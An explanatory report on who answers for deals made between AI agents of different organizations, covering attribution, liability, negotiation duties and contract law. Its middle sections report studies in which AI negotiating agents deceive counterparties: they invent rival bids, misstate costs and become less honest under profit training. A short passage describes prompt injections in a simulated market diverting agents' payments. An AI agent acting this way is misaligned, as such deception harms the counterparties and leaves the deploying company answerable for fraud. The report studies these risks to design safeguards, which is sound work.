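# Accountability when AI agents from different organizations transact with each other

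## Agents, organizations and the ways they deal with each other

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as negotiating a price or placing an order, to reach a goal without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to buy supplies, handle customers' questions and pay invoices, and some of these agents now deal with other companies' agents. Each company can usually name someone who answers for its own agent. But when a deal or a loss results from what two or more agents did together, it is much less clear who should answer for it and who should pay.

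A water pump manufacturer's purchasing agent might ask for bids on brass fittings and agree on an order with a supplier's sales agent. The sales agent then books a truck through a freight broker's agent. Nobody at the three companies may read any of these exchanges until the invoice arrives.

The pump maker, the supplier and the freight broker are the deploying organizations, meaning that each uses an agent that acts on its behalf. To the pump maker, the supplier (or its agent) is the counterparty, and vice versa. Each agent has at least one provider, a company that supplies the model, the agent software or a finished agent that the provider hosts. If the purchasing agent and the sales agent meet on an online marketplace, the company that runs the marketplace is the platform operator. Among the staff, a purchasing manager at the pump maker wrote its agent's mandate, meaning what the agent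 has authority to do. The mandate lets the agent buy fittings of a certain grade, up to 6,000 a month, at no more than $3.50 each. Someone at the supplier set a floor price, and someone at the freight broker set the rates. Outsiders are those who agreed to none of this, such as a hospital waiting for its pumps or a motorist driving behind the truck.

### What it means to answer for a deal

Suppose the provider of the purchasing agent ships a faulty software update. The factory needs 500 fittings, but the agent orders 5,000 at $3 each. Both the quantity and the price are within the mandate.

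Attribution means treating an automated system's action as the act of a particular person or organization. It is fairly easy here because the supplier received an ordinary order from an agent acting within its mandate. A court would very likely treat the order as the pump maker's own, though the exact rules depend on the applicable contract law.

Liability is a legal duty to bear a loss or compensate someone, and attribution alone does not determine who has it. The order is the pump maker's whether or not its provider must compensate it. The pump maker therefore owes the supplier $15,000, including $13,500 for fittings it has no use for. If the provider agreed to cover losses from defective updates, it owes the pump maker the $13,500. If the provider's contract validly excludes such losses, the pump maker bears the loss.

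In *Contracting By Agent*, the lawyer Patel (2026) separates much the same questions for purchases by agents in general: who acted, whether the agent had authority, which terms the buyer assented to and who bears the loss. A good answer to one can leave the others open. In one of Patel's examples, a company's procurement agent places a routine order through a software interface, and the supplier's current terms contain new limits on the supplier's liability that no human has reviewed. The buyer may accept the order and still dispute whether it agreed to those limits.

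Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, which can judge that conduct and impose consequences. It can involve different parties than liability does. The purchasing manager has to explain to the pump maker why the mandate allowed 6,000 fittings a month with no check against stock, and may face consequences even if the provider refunds every dollar. The supplier, which has been paid, has no obvious claim to an explanation.

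The agent cannot take the manager's place in this relation. It can produce a log, or a text that reads like an explanation, but there is little anyone can do to it afterwards. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to agents. They want an identifiable party to answer for each agent, including the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. For the fittings order, that would make three parties answerable, one per agent. This is a good start, but it would not settle how the three should divide responsibility for what their agents did jointly.

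A role obligation is a duty someone has because of the position they hold. The purchasing manager owes loyalty to the pump maker and the supplier's sales staff owe it to the supplier, so the manager should seek a low price and the sales staff a high one. Someone can breach a role obligation without causing any loss. A manager who writes the mandate so that only a friend's firm can qualify betrays the pump maker, even if the friend charges the market price and there may be nothing to compensate. The order still counts as the pump maker's.

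Reid and colleagues use "attribution" to mean assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents and organizations whose actions produced it, which differs from the legal sense. A causal investigation would trace the surplus fittings to the provider's update, while legal attribution leads to the pump maker. Both findings are correct, but the parties to a dispute can seriously misunderstand each other if they use the word in different senses.

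The surplus order is an easy case because it had a single faulty component. In a harder case, the sales agent enters the weight of one pallet in a field labelled "weight", and the freight broker's agent reads it as the weight of the whole load. The broker's agent then books a truck that is too small, and the overloaded truck fails to stop in time and hits a car. Each agent did what its own company had configured it to do, but the two companies meant different things by the same field name, which Reid and colleagues call semantic divergence.

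According to Anita Srinivasan's blog post on liability for systems of several agents, California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan notes that the statute does not specify how this works when the systems of three different companies interact. The injured motorist may know every company involved and still be unable to show which of them caused the accident.

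### Who can set the rules, inspect an agent and stop it

A company's options for dealing with another company's agent depend mostly on what the two companies agreed before their agents interacted. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organization governs every agent in the system. The pump maker might have a stock-control agent that passes requests to its purchasing agent. The company writes the rules for both agents, can read their logs and test them together, and can switch either off. If a vendor hosts the agent or the model, Reid and colleagues treat the company and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent. The company keeps authority over the system even where the vendor has to carry out some of the controls.

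Companies can wrongly believe that they are in this setting. A pump maker's purchasing agent designed to deal with human salespeople leaves it when one of them starts using an agent. The system then includes an agent that the pump maker does not govern, even though the pump maker may have changed nothing.

Under federated governance, several organizations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. The participants may write the rules themselves, as in a standing agreement between the pump maker and its supplier, or a platform operator may set them as terms of entry. The contractual part of the arrangement covers matters such as dispute resolution, liability and how each company may configure its agent. The technical part consists of common message formats, shared identity checks and monitoring across all participants.

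Inspection is much weaker when the agents belong to different organizations. The pump maker can examine its own agent but cannot see the design, configuration or running state of the supplier's agent, and the two companies keep their logs on separate systems. The shared rules can partly make up for this by requiring disclosure or joint testing. The power to stop agents is also divided. Each company can halt its own agent, and a platform operator can suspend agents from trading or pause the market.

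However, stopping an agent does not undo commitments it has already made. Once the supplier has accepted the order and shipped the goods, the pump maker needs the supplier's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court to reverse the order, and all of these work at human speed. A company can also act too late to control its own agent. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer cuts its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 in the middle of a negotiation, but the agent, which checked the limit only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit.

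Open environments have no common authority. Each organization sets rules for its own agent, and some may adopt voluntary standards, such as credentials that show which organization an agent belongs to. When dealing with another party, an organization can check only the claims that party can prove. It may not know whose agent it is dealing with, or whether it is dealing with an agent at all. For example, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found over 1.5 million agents but could find only around 17,000 human principals behind them. An owner can shut down its own agent, but no one has the authority to shut down agents across the whole environment.

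Reid and colleagues advise companies in this setting to assume that any counterparty may be hostile. A company can restrict its agent to a narrow set of actions, so that little can go wrong, or give the agent more freedom and rely on shared infrastructure for identity and reputation. That infrastructure is still largely immature, so the first option looks like the realistic one for most businesses.

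A single order can involve more than one of these settings. The pump maker and the supplier may deal under the rules of a marketplace, while the supplier's sales agent finds the freight broker's agent through a public directory. The delivery depends on an agent that the marketplace operator has not admitted and cannot suspend. Reid and colleagues stress that a company enters a setting through its own deployment decisions. The supplier did so here, but it also made part of that decision for the pump maker.

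### What companies actually use

In the best-established use of agents between companies, a buyer's agent negotiates with people on the seller's side. Walmart uses software from the company Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers within set limits. Activant Capital's *Agentic Procurement* (2026) reports that Walmart reached agreement with 68% of the suppliers it approached this way and extended its payment terms by 35 days on average. Those figures come from Pactum, and Activant invests in this industry, so they are probably flattering, but the system is certainly in production. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) lists Maersk and Vodafone alongside Walmart as running AI negotiators at scale, with binding terms, and an article from O'Reilly describes Maersk's agents dealing with more than 50 carrier partnerships under predefined parameters. In freight, HappyRobot's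 agents negotiate rates by phone and email for operators including DHL and Ryder. According to Reid and colleagues, the suppliers that negotiate with Pactum's agents are human, as are most of the carriers that negotiate with HappyRobot's.

Some live deals already have software on both sides. The clearest evidence is from Keelvar, which runs a platform for sourcing events (requests for bids from suppliers). *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, by Keelvar's chief executive (Holland, 2026), dates the first events with agents on both sides to December 2025, when there were 74. In July 2026 there were 1,420, about 8% of all events on the platform that month. Growth was uneven, and the three-month average was closer to 670. Most of the growth was in freight, parcels, repeat packaging orders and similar purchases, where requests are frequent and a formula sets the price.

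These are a vendor's own numbers, and they count events in which at least one supplier responded through an agent, whether or not that supplier won. Many of the suppliers' agents may also not be AI agents in the sense used here. The suppliers encode their pricing logic in advance, and the software applies it to each request and each round of feedback, which may involve no planning. This would explain why Activant Capital wrote in September 2026 that the market still lacked an agent that answers a buyer's agent with a counteroffer. The distinction has little effect on accountability, since a supplier still has to honour a bid that its software computed from a rate card. It matters more for prediction, because a company can work out beforehand what a pricing formula will do but often cannot do so for an agent that plans its own negotiation.

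Outside procurement, agents have a more limited role. Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026 and found that most companies confined their outward-facing agents to narrow tasks, such as extracting information from documents or answering customers from a fixed handbook, and that systems designed for several agents to coordinate were rare.

Agent payments between companies are partly at the pilot stage. In October 2026 Visa and the billing companies BILL and Billtrust announced a pilot in which agents pay approved invoices through suppliers' portals from start to finish. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) describes it as the first live pilot of this kind. The agents use tokenized credentials, which stand in for the real payment details, and no human authenticates the payment, according to *Visa teams up with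 billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (Business Standard, 2026). The payments company Melio had already launched a network through which buyers pay into their suppliers' accounts-receivable systems (*Melio Launches Agent-Powered B2B Network to Pay Suppliers Without New Portals*, PYMNTS, 2026). Consumer payments are further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay has operated in Australia since January 2026, and the merchant and the banks on both sides can see that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase.

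The retailer Walmart is another example of a platform operator writing rules for other people's agents. Its *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026), published in October, announced a gateway for outside shopping agents and new terms for them. The gateway was to begin as a beta test for companies and developers, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026).

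The research firm Gartner forecasts that agents will handle 90% of purchasing between businesses by 2028. Holland predicts that more than half of Keelvar's events will have agents on both sides by the end of 2027, which would be at least a sixfold rise in their share from July 2026. Researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins ran over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents in an experiment, which provides evidence about how agents bargain but not about how many companies let them.

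Agents from different companies already have the technical means to communicate. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents exchange messages and tasks, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to outside tools and data. Payment protocols include OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, Google's Agent Payments Protocol and x402, which lets software pay in stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency. The existence of a protocol is weak evidence that companies trade over it, and a common message format does not establish who is responsible for a message. Srinivasan argues that, without a reliable way to identify agents, nobody can trace a harmful action to the company that built the agent, even with a complete log. The US standards agency NIST made agent identity and authentication a research priority in its AI Agent Standards Initiative, announced in February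 2026.

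## What a purchasing agent and a sales agent owe to each side

A human buyer at the pump maker has duties to both their employer and the supplier. The buyer owes the employer loyalty, must follow its lawful instructions, such as a price ceiling, and must keep its secrets, for example that the factory will run out of fittings on Thursday. The supplier's sales staff owe the same duties to their own company.

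Each agent owes the other side much less than it owes its own employer. Both know that the other works for a different employer and wants a different price. But a buyer who lies about an important fact to get a better deal commits fraud or misrepresentation in most legal systems, and the employer may be liable. Some systems also require good faith during negotiations. Under German law, parties must consider each other's interests from the time they start negotiating, so a company that pretends to want a deal it has already ruled out may have to compensate the supplier. English law has no general duty to negotiate in good faith. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords found such a duty incompatible with the adversarial position of negotiating parties. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code requires good faith in performing and enforcing a contract for goods, but not in negotiating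 it.

An employer can therefore ask a buyer to get the lowest price but not to commit fraud. When the pump maker replaces the buyer with an AI agent, it writes the price and quantity it wants into the agent's mandate. It often leaves out what it owes the supplier, because human buyers already knew that.

### Who holds the duties when software negotiates

A person or an organization has to hold these duties, because nobody can effectively punish an agent or make it pay. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) would still like to give agents a larger role, and they set out a research programme for software agents that explain their own conduct and demand explanations from other agents. They suggest that a rational agent would put more resources into goals it has to answer for. Such agents could make it much quicker to find out what happened in a negotiation, but they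 still could not repay a supplier.

Suppose the purchasing agent's mandate is to get the lowest price it can, up to $3.50 a fitting. The sales agent quotes $3. The purchasing agent replies that another foundry has offered $2.70, though no other foundry has quoted a price, and the sales agent comes down to $2.80. Nobody told the purchasing agent to invent an offer, and the pump maker's staff don't read the exchange for months.

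AI agents have lied about competing offers in simulations. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, which covers a test of models running simulated businesses, describes Claude Fable 5 falsely telling a supplier that a competing distributor was quoting less. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 fabricated competitors' quotes in Andon Labs' tests. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had already found models inventing alternatives to the deal on offer, most often OpenAI's o4-mini. According to Andon Labs, such tactics had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8 but returned in Fable 5, so a company cannot assume that a newer model will be more honest.

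At the pump maker, the purchasing manager wrote the mandate and also runs purchasing, but larger companies often divide these jobs. The person who wrote the mandate made the last human decision before the agent began to negotiate, and the wording can matter a great deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over the quantity and price of a supply contract. The prompts told both agents how costly delay was for each side. This setting explained 90% of the variation the experiment produced in how the two sides divided the gains. The person who writes the mandate should answer for its instructions because they have that much influence over the result.

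It is harder to blame the writer for the invented bid, because the writer said nothing about rival bids. In the bidding experiments of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents deceived by default at a rate above 0.84, without permission. A writer who knows of such results can be at fault for not prohibiting deception, but one who can neither choose the model nor read its messages is in a poor position to carry the whole duty.

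The manager of the purchasing function let an agent negotiate with this supplier, and usually could have ordered trial runs, read a sample of the messages and switched the agent off. If a human buyer had invented the bid, dealing with it would also have been the manager's job. However, the manager owes this diligence to the pump maker, not to the supplier. The manager may also be looking at the wrong evidence. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its profit in bargaining, with no reward for deception. The model got better prices but became less honest, which a manager who saw only the prices would miss.

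The arguments for holding the organization accountable are mostly practical. The pump maker kept the extra 20 cents a fitting and chose the provider. The supplier knows who the pump maker is and can expect it to be able to pay. But if only the organization is accountable, everyone inside it can treat the occasional invented bid as a normal business expense.

It probably makes most sense to divide the duties by who is owed them. The organization should owe the supplier honesty, because the supplier dealt with the organization and cannot find out who configured what. Employees still owe the organization loyalty, obedience and confidentiality. The manager is responsible for using this agent and supervising it, and the writer is responsible for making sure the mandate states what the company wants. In the example, the pump maker should tell the supplier and return the 20 cents. The manager has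 to explain why nobody tested the agent for this, while the writer has little to explain unless someone had warned them.

The answer can change over time, because fraud generally requires that someone knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. At first, probably nobody at the pump maker met that condition. Once an employee has read the log and left the agent running unchanged, the company will find it much harder to call the next invented bid an accident.

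### Bluffing and lying

A reserve price is the worst price that a side would still accept. The pump maker's is $3.50, and its agent may keep that secret. Negotiators also have a fair amount of leeway to misstate their reserve price. The American Bar Association's conduct rules for lawyers, for example, recognize a convention that a party's statement about what settlement it would accept is ordinarily not a statement of material fact. Negotiators expect some posturing about this, so few rely on such statements.

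A claim to have a rival bid is a factual claim, and the listener has good reason to change its price in response. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court of Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had made up a higher offer from someone else. Claims about cost are also factual. A court can check "these cost us $2.80 to make" against the accounts, whereas "we won't go below $2.80" describes a bargaining position.

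Letting agents hide their reserve prices does not seem to make deals worse overall. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten models in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. In one version, each agent knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, and in another it knew every exact figure. With exact figures, agents demanded more and missed deals that would have benefited both sides. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 95% of the available gains when they knew only the rankings and 64% when they knew the exact figures. Copies of Grok 4.7 fell from 97% to 62%.

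When one buyer bargained with one seller, the effect of full information depended on the model. Erdogan and colleagues scored an even split as 1 and no deal as 0. Full information raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 0.71 to 0.83 and cut Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. A rule that forced agents to reveal their limits would therefore not reliably make deals fairer.

Without instructions on the matter, agents mislead the other side as well as withhold information. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, haggle over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. Another model read the transcripts and rated how truthful each agent was about its reserve price, from 0 for an outright lie to 4 for helping the other side at its own expense. A 1 meant misleading but technically true claims, and a 2 meant withholding information. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 1.11, and the two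 GPT models about 1.36. In one bargain, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller misrepresented its cost twice, once by stating a floor about $1 above the real one.

A second judging model ranked the experiments almost identically but classified more of the statements as outright lies. Whether a statement is an outright lie matters legally, so a company that uses a model to monitor its agent's honesty should first write down what it counts as one.

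Misleading the other side did not get these off-the-shelf models better prices. When only one side knew the other's reserve price, the uninformed side got more than half of the gains with all five models, partly because it opened with tougher offers. Banning false statements therefore seems unlikely to worsen the prices these models get, but it could do so for an agent trained for profit. When the researchers removed the messages, leaving only numerical offers, their profit-trained buyer lost almost all of its price advantage, so the advantage had probably come from what the buyer wrote.

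A company can also restrict its agent to sending only a price, a quantity and a date. The agent then cannot invent a foundry, but it also cannot explain a delivery problem. Liang and Xu found that this restriction changed how the buyer and seller split the gains. With GPT-5-mini on both sides, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51%.

### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on a company's liability for what its software told someone. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but a page it linked to ruled this out. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, and Air Canada refused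 to refund the difference.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which does not require an intent to deceive. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and made negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for the whole site. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

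On this reasoning, the pump maker could hardly defend itself by saying that its agent had made up the rival bid on its own. The ruling carries limited weight, though, because it comes from a small-claims tribunal that cannot bind other courts. In a post to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary on the lawyer Barry Sookman's website, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

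The tribunal's reasoning depends in several places on Moffatt being a human customer. It found his reliance reasonable because customers should not have to double-check one part of a website against another, but an agent can read the linked page in about a second. If the supplier sued over the invented bid, the pump maker might argue that any competent sales agent would have asked to see the quote. It is unclear whether a court would hold the supplier to the standard of a careful salesperson or of good software.

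Nobody at the supplier believed in the rival bid or even saw it, so a court would have to treat the sales agent's change of price as the supplier's own reliance. This seems natural, because otherwise companies could deceive each other's agents without liability. Causation might even be easier to prove than with people, because the supplier could rerun the negotiation many times without the false claim and compare the prices.

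How easily an agent can be misled also depends on its model. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft in which some businesses added fake awards, invented reviews or prompt injections (text that poses as an instruction to the agent reading it) to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted practically all of these manipulations. GPT-4o and two small open models did not, and prompt injections often diverted all of their payments to the manipulative business. If only reasonable reliance counts, a company could lose its case over a deception that a better agent would have resisted.

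The duty of care is uncertain too. The tribunal based it on the relationship between a service provider and a consumer, and two companies that bargain at arm's length can expect less care from each other. Their contract may also say that neither relies on anything outside the agreed terms. Air Canada raised a contractual defence but did not produce the relevant part of the contract.

### How well agents serve their own side

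A spending limit is the simplest instruction a company can give. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) paired nine models as buyers and sellers of 50 real products, from electronics to houses. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no sensible deal exists and both agents should walk away. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model broke its limit.

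| Model | As buyer, paid more than its budget | As seller, sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

No purchasing agent overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price. Overspending happened when budgets were tight and the agent made a deal it should have walked away from.

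These models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and better, more recent models rarely make this mistake. Liang and Xu told every agent to reject contracts that would lose it money. Older models such as GPT-4o-mini still made deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and 0.0% for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. A short program that blocks any order outside the mandate costs so little that a company should have one whichever model it uses.

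An agent can keep within every limit and still serve its company badly. The buyers that Zhu and colleagues tested bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and their average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points with the budget. Some paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it, although they had been instructed not to reveal it unless necessary. The pump maker's $3.50 ceiling may therefore raise the price it pays.

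The agents in Bansal and colleagues' market also made little effort to compare offers. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time. A human buyer who always took the first quote would be expected to explain why. Longer lists of businesses made the results worse. With Claude Sonnet 4, the benefit to consumers fell by 65% when the search returned a hundred businesses instead of three. All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

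Confidentiality may be the hardest duty to secure through instructions. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 shop for headphones in 720 conversations. In half of them, the buyer's agent had a dollar limit between $50 and $500 and strict orders to keep it secret. In the other half, it had only a description of the customer, such as a graduate student or an audiophile, which the researchers had written to suggest one of the same limits. Another copy of the model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

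The estimate rose by only 21 cents for each extra dollar in the limit when the agent had a secret number, but by a full dollar when it had a description of the customer. It still rose by 93 cents after the researchers removed the customer's job, possessions and circumstances from the transcripts. The remaining clues were which features the agent asked about and how it reacted to prices. Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence, meaning that the agent reveals the limit by behaving in character. Telling the agent to be discreet does not help much, because it never discloses anything it was told to hide.

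The study covers consumers and one small model, but companies plausibly have the same problem. If the mandate explains that the fittings are for a hospital's order and that production stops on Thursday without them, the agent will ask about express delivery and show little interest in cheaper, slower options. The supplier can infer from this that the buyer is in a hurry, and the person who put the explanation into the mandate is the one who gave that away.

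### When one side has the better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents of unequal strength by having them trade real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then traded on Slack for a week without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but the employees exchanged goods based on only one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

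Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for the same broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, so participants could not make up for a weaker model that way.

The people Haiku represented got worse deals but hardly noticed. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

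Companies could lose larger sums if their agent is weaker than the other side's. When Zhu and colleagues set weak sellers against DeepSeek-R1, a strong buyer, the sellers took in 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 did as a seller. Weak buyers paid a strong seller only 1% or 2% extra. But a more capable model is not always a better negotiator. In Liang and Xu's tests, Qwen3-Max was one of the most capable models overall, yet as a seller it kept only 27% of the gains against other providers' flagship models, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%.

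One view is that the stronger side owes the weaker nothing extra. Companies have always been able to hire better negotiators than their suppliers have, and a buyer who goes easy on a weak salesperson lets the employer down. A supplier that keeps losing can buy a better agent, which Anthropic's employees could not do in the experiment. The pump maker also does not normally know which model the supplier uses. Even if it did, results like Qwen3-Max's suggest it might not be able to tell which side had the advantage.

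However, a company has to notice that it is losing before it can do anything about it. The people with weaker agents in Project Deal rated their deals as perfectly fair. Some of a strong agent's gains also have little to do with skill. In Zhu and colleagues' study, weaker seller agents sometimes sold below cost, and some buyer agents revealed their budgets when asked. A human buyer who saw a salesperson sell below cost would suspect a misread price list and perhaps say so. Whether the deal would bind the supplier is a separate question.

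The better rule is probably that a company may use a stronger agent but may not knowingly exploit a broken one. This can be hard to apply because the purchasing agent cannot see the supplier's costs, and a price of $1.90 could be a malfunction or a clearance sale. When a price falls far outside the normal range, or the other agent starts to reveal its own instructions, the purchasing agent could pause and refer the deal to a person, who can then call the supplier. The pump maker would miss the occasional bargain, but it would want the same call from a customer if its own agent broke down.

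A company owes the other side more when it chose that side's agent. If a large buyer requires its small suppliers to bid through a particular agent, they cannot switch to a better one, and the buyer gains from that agent's weaknesses. The buyer should at least test the agent against its own purchasing agent and show the suppliers the results.

### What to write down before the agent negotiates

A company that relied on its human buyers to know these things has to spell them out for an agent, either in the mandate or in the software around it. It also has to decide who answers for each. For the pump maker, the document might fit on a page:

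- Honesty towards the supplier comes before price. The agent may refuse to reveal its reserve price, but it may mention a rival bid only if the company has one on file. It may not state a cost, a stock level or a deadline that the company's records contradict. If it breaks these rules in testing, it gets to send only numbers.
- Software outside the model blocks any order above $3.50 a fitting or 6,000 fittings a month.
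- The agent collects at least three quotes before it accepts one, unless the manager has approved a single supplier. The manager compares the prices it pays with the market, and not just with the ceiling.
- The mandate contains only what the agent needs in order to negotiate. The reason for a rush order stays out of it.
- The agent refers a deal to a named employee when the price is far below the usual range or the other agent appears to be malfunctioning.
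- The purchasing manager answers for the decision to use the agent and reads a sample of its messages every week. Whoever writes the mandate signs it.
- When an employee finds that the agent made a false statement, the company tells the supplier within two working days and offers to correct the price. The agent stops negotiating until someone has fixed the cause.
- The company repeats its tests, including one that tempts the agent to invent a bid, whenever the provider changes the model.

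## When an agent's deal binds the organization that used it

A mandate limits what an agent should agree to, but the other company usually cannot see it. If the pump maker regrets an order its agent placed, a court will ask first whether the two companies made a contract, then whether the agent's part in it was the pump maker's own act, and finally, if so, whether the pump maker can get out of it.

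Companies can easily confuse denying that a contract exists with asking to be released from one. In law, "Our agent should never have agreed to that" is nearly always a request for release, and the grounds for release are narrow.

### Whether the companies made a contract

In most legal systems, two parties make a contract when one accepts the other's offer. Common-law courts ask what the parties' words and conduct would have meant to a reasonable person, so it matters little that nobody at the pump maker was thinking about fittings at the time. But some lawyers doubted whether two programs could make a contract, because a contract is traditionally a meeting of two wills and a program has no will.

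Legislatures have largely removed the doubt about whether programs can form a contract without human review. The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which the Uniform Law Commission drafted in 1999 and every state except New York has enacted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that a party uses to start an action or respond to a message without an individual's review. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. The drafters mostly had simple ordering systems in mind, but in their official comment they anticipated programs that would learn and act autonomously, and left courts free to read the definition to include them.

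The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), has published an international counterpart, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, with a guide. A model law is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed the steps that formed it or intervened in them. The same rule covers each individual step, such as an acceptance.

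A company can still raise any other objection. For example, if an earlier agreement between the companies requires a person to approve large orders, Article 5 does not override it. It may also be unclear which message was the offer. In *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, the Parliament of Mauritius adopted the usual rule that a proposal open to everyone who uses a system is only an invitation to make offers, unless it clearly indicates otherwise. Under that rule, if the sales agent posts a price for all buyers, the pump maker's order is the offer, and the supplier can turn it down.

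Two agents can also exchange matching messages without agreeing on the same thing. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), an English court let a buyer refuse cotton that arrived on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name had sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December, and each side meant a different one. The same problem could arise if a purchasing agent orders 60 boxes, meaning boxes of 100, from a supplier whose boxes hold 500. Courts rarely release a buyer over such a misunderstanding, though. If one meaning is more reasonable in the trade, they normally hold both companies to it.

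### Whose act it was

Under Article 7 of the Model Law, if the two companies have agreed on how to attribute an automated system's actions, that procedure applies first. Otherwise, the article attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". That person cannot avoid attribution just because the outcome was unexpected.

It is not always obvious who uses a system. The pump maker's agent may run on a provider's computers and trade on a platform operator's marketplace. In its guide, UNCITRAL recommends looking for the person with the strongest link to the action and lists five factors that may help:

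- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action
- who benefited from the action
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade usage and the parties' established practices.

For an order of brass fittings, nearly all of these factors point to the pump maker. It put the agent to work, set the price and quantity, and receives the fittings. The provider controls the model but gets only a subscription fee. A year of monthly invoices from the supplier to the pump maker would also support attributing the order to the pump maker, even if nobody there knew about that particular order.

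A purchasing service that buys for 40 small manufacturers is a harder case. Suppose it runs one agent, pools their orders and chooses the suppliers. The service controls the agent and may be its user under Article 7, while the manufacturers receive most of the benefit. Whether the deal binds the manufacturers would then depend on the ordinary law of agency, which lets one person make contracts for another. Article 7 leaves that law in place.

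Article 7 also does not help establish whether a message came from the pump maker's agent. If a thief steals the agent's credentials and orders $18,000 of fittings, the companies need a rule on authentication. Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and a party can prove this in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure works.

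No country appears to have enacted the Model Law so far. UNCITRAL's September status overview (2026) covers eleven of its other model laws but not this one, so it could have missed an early adopter. By contrast, more than 90 countries had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce by the time it adopted the new one in July 2024.

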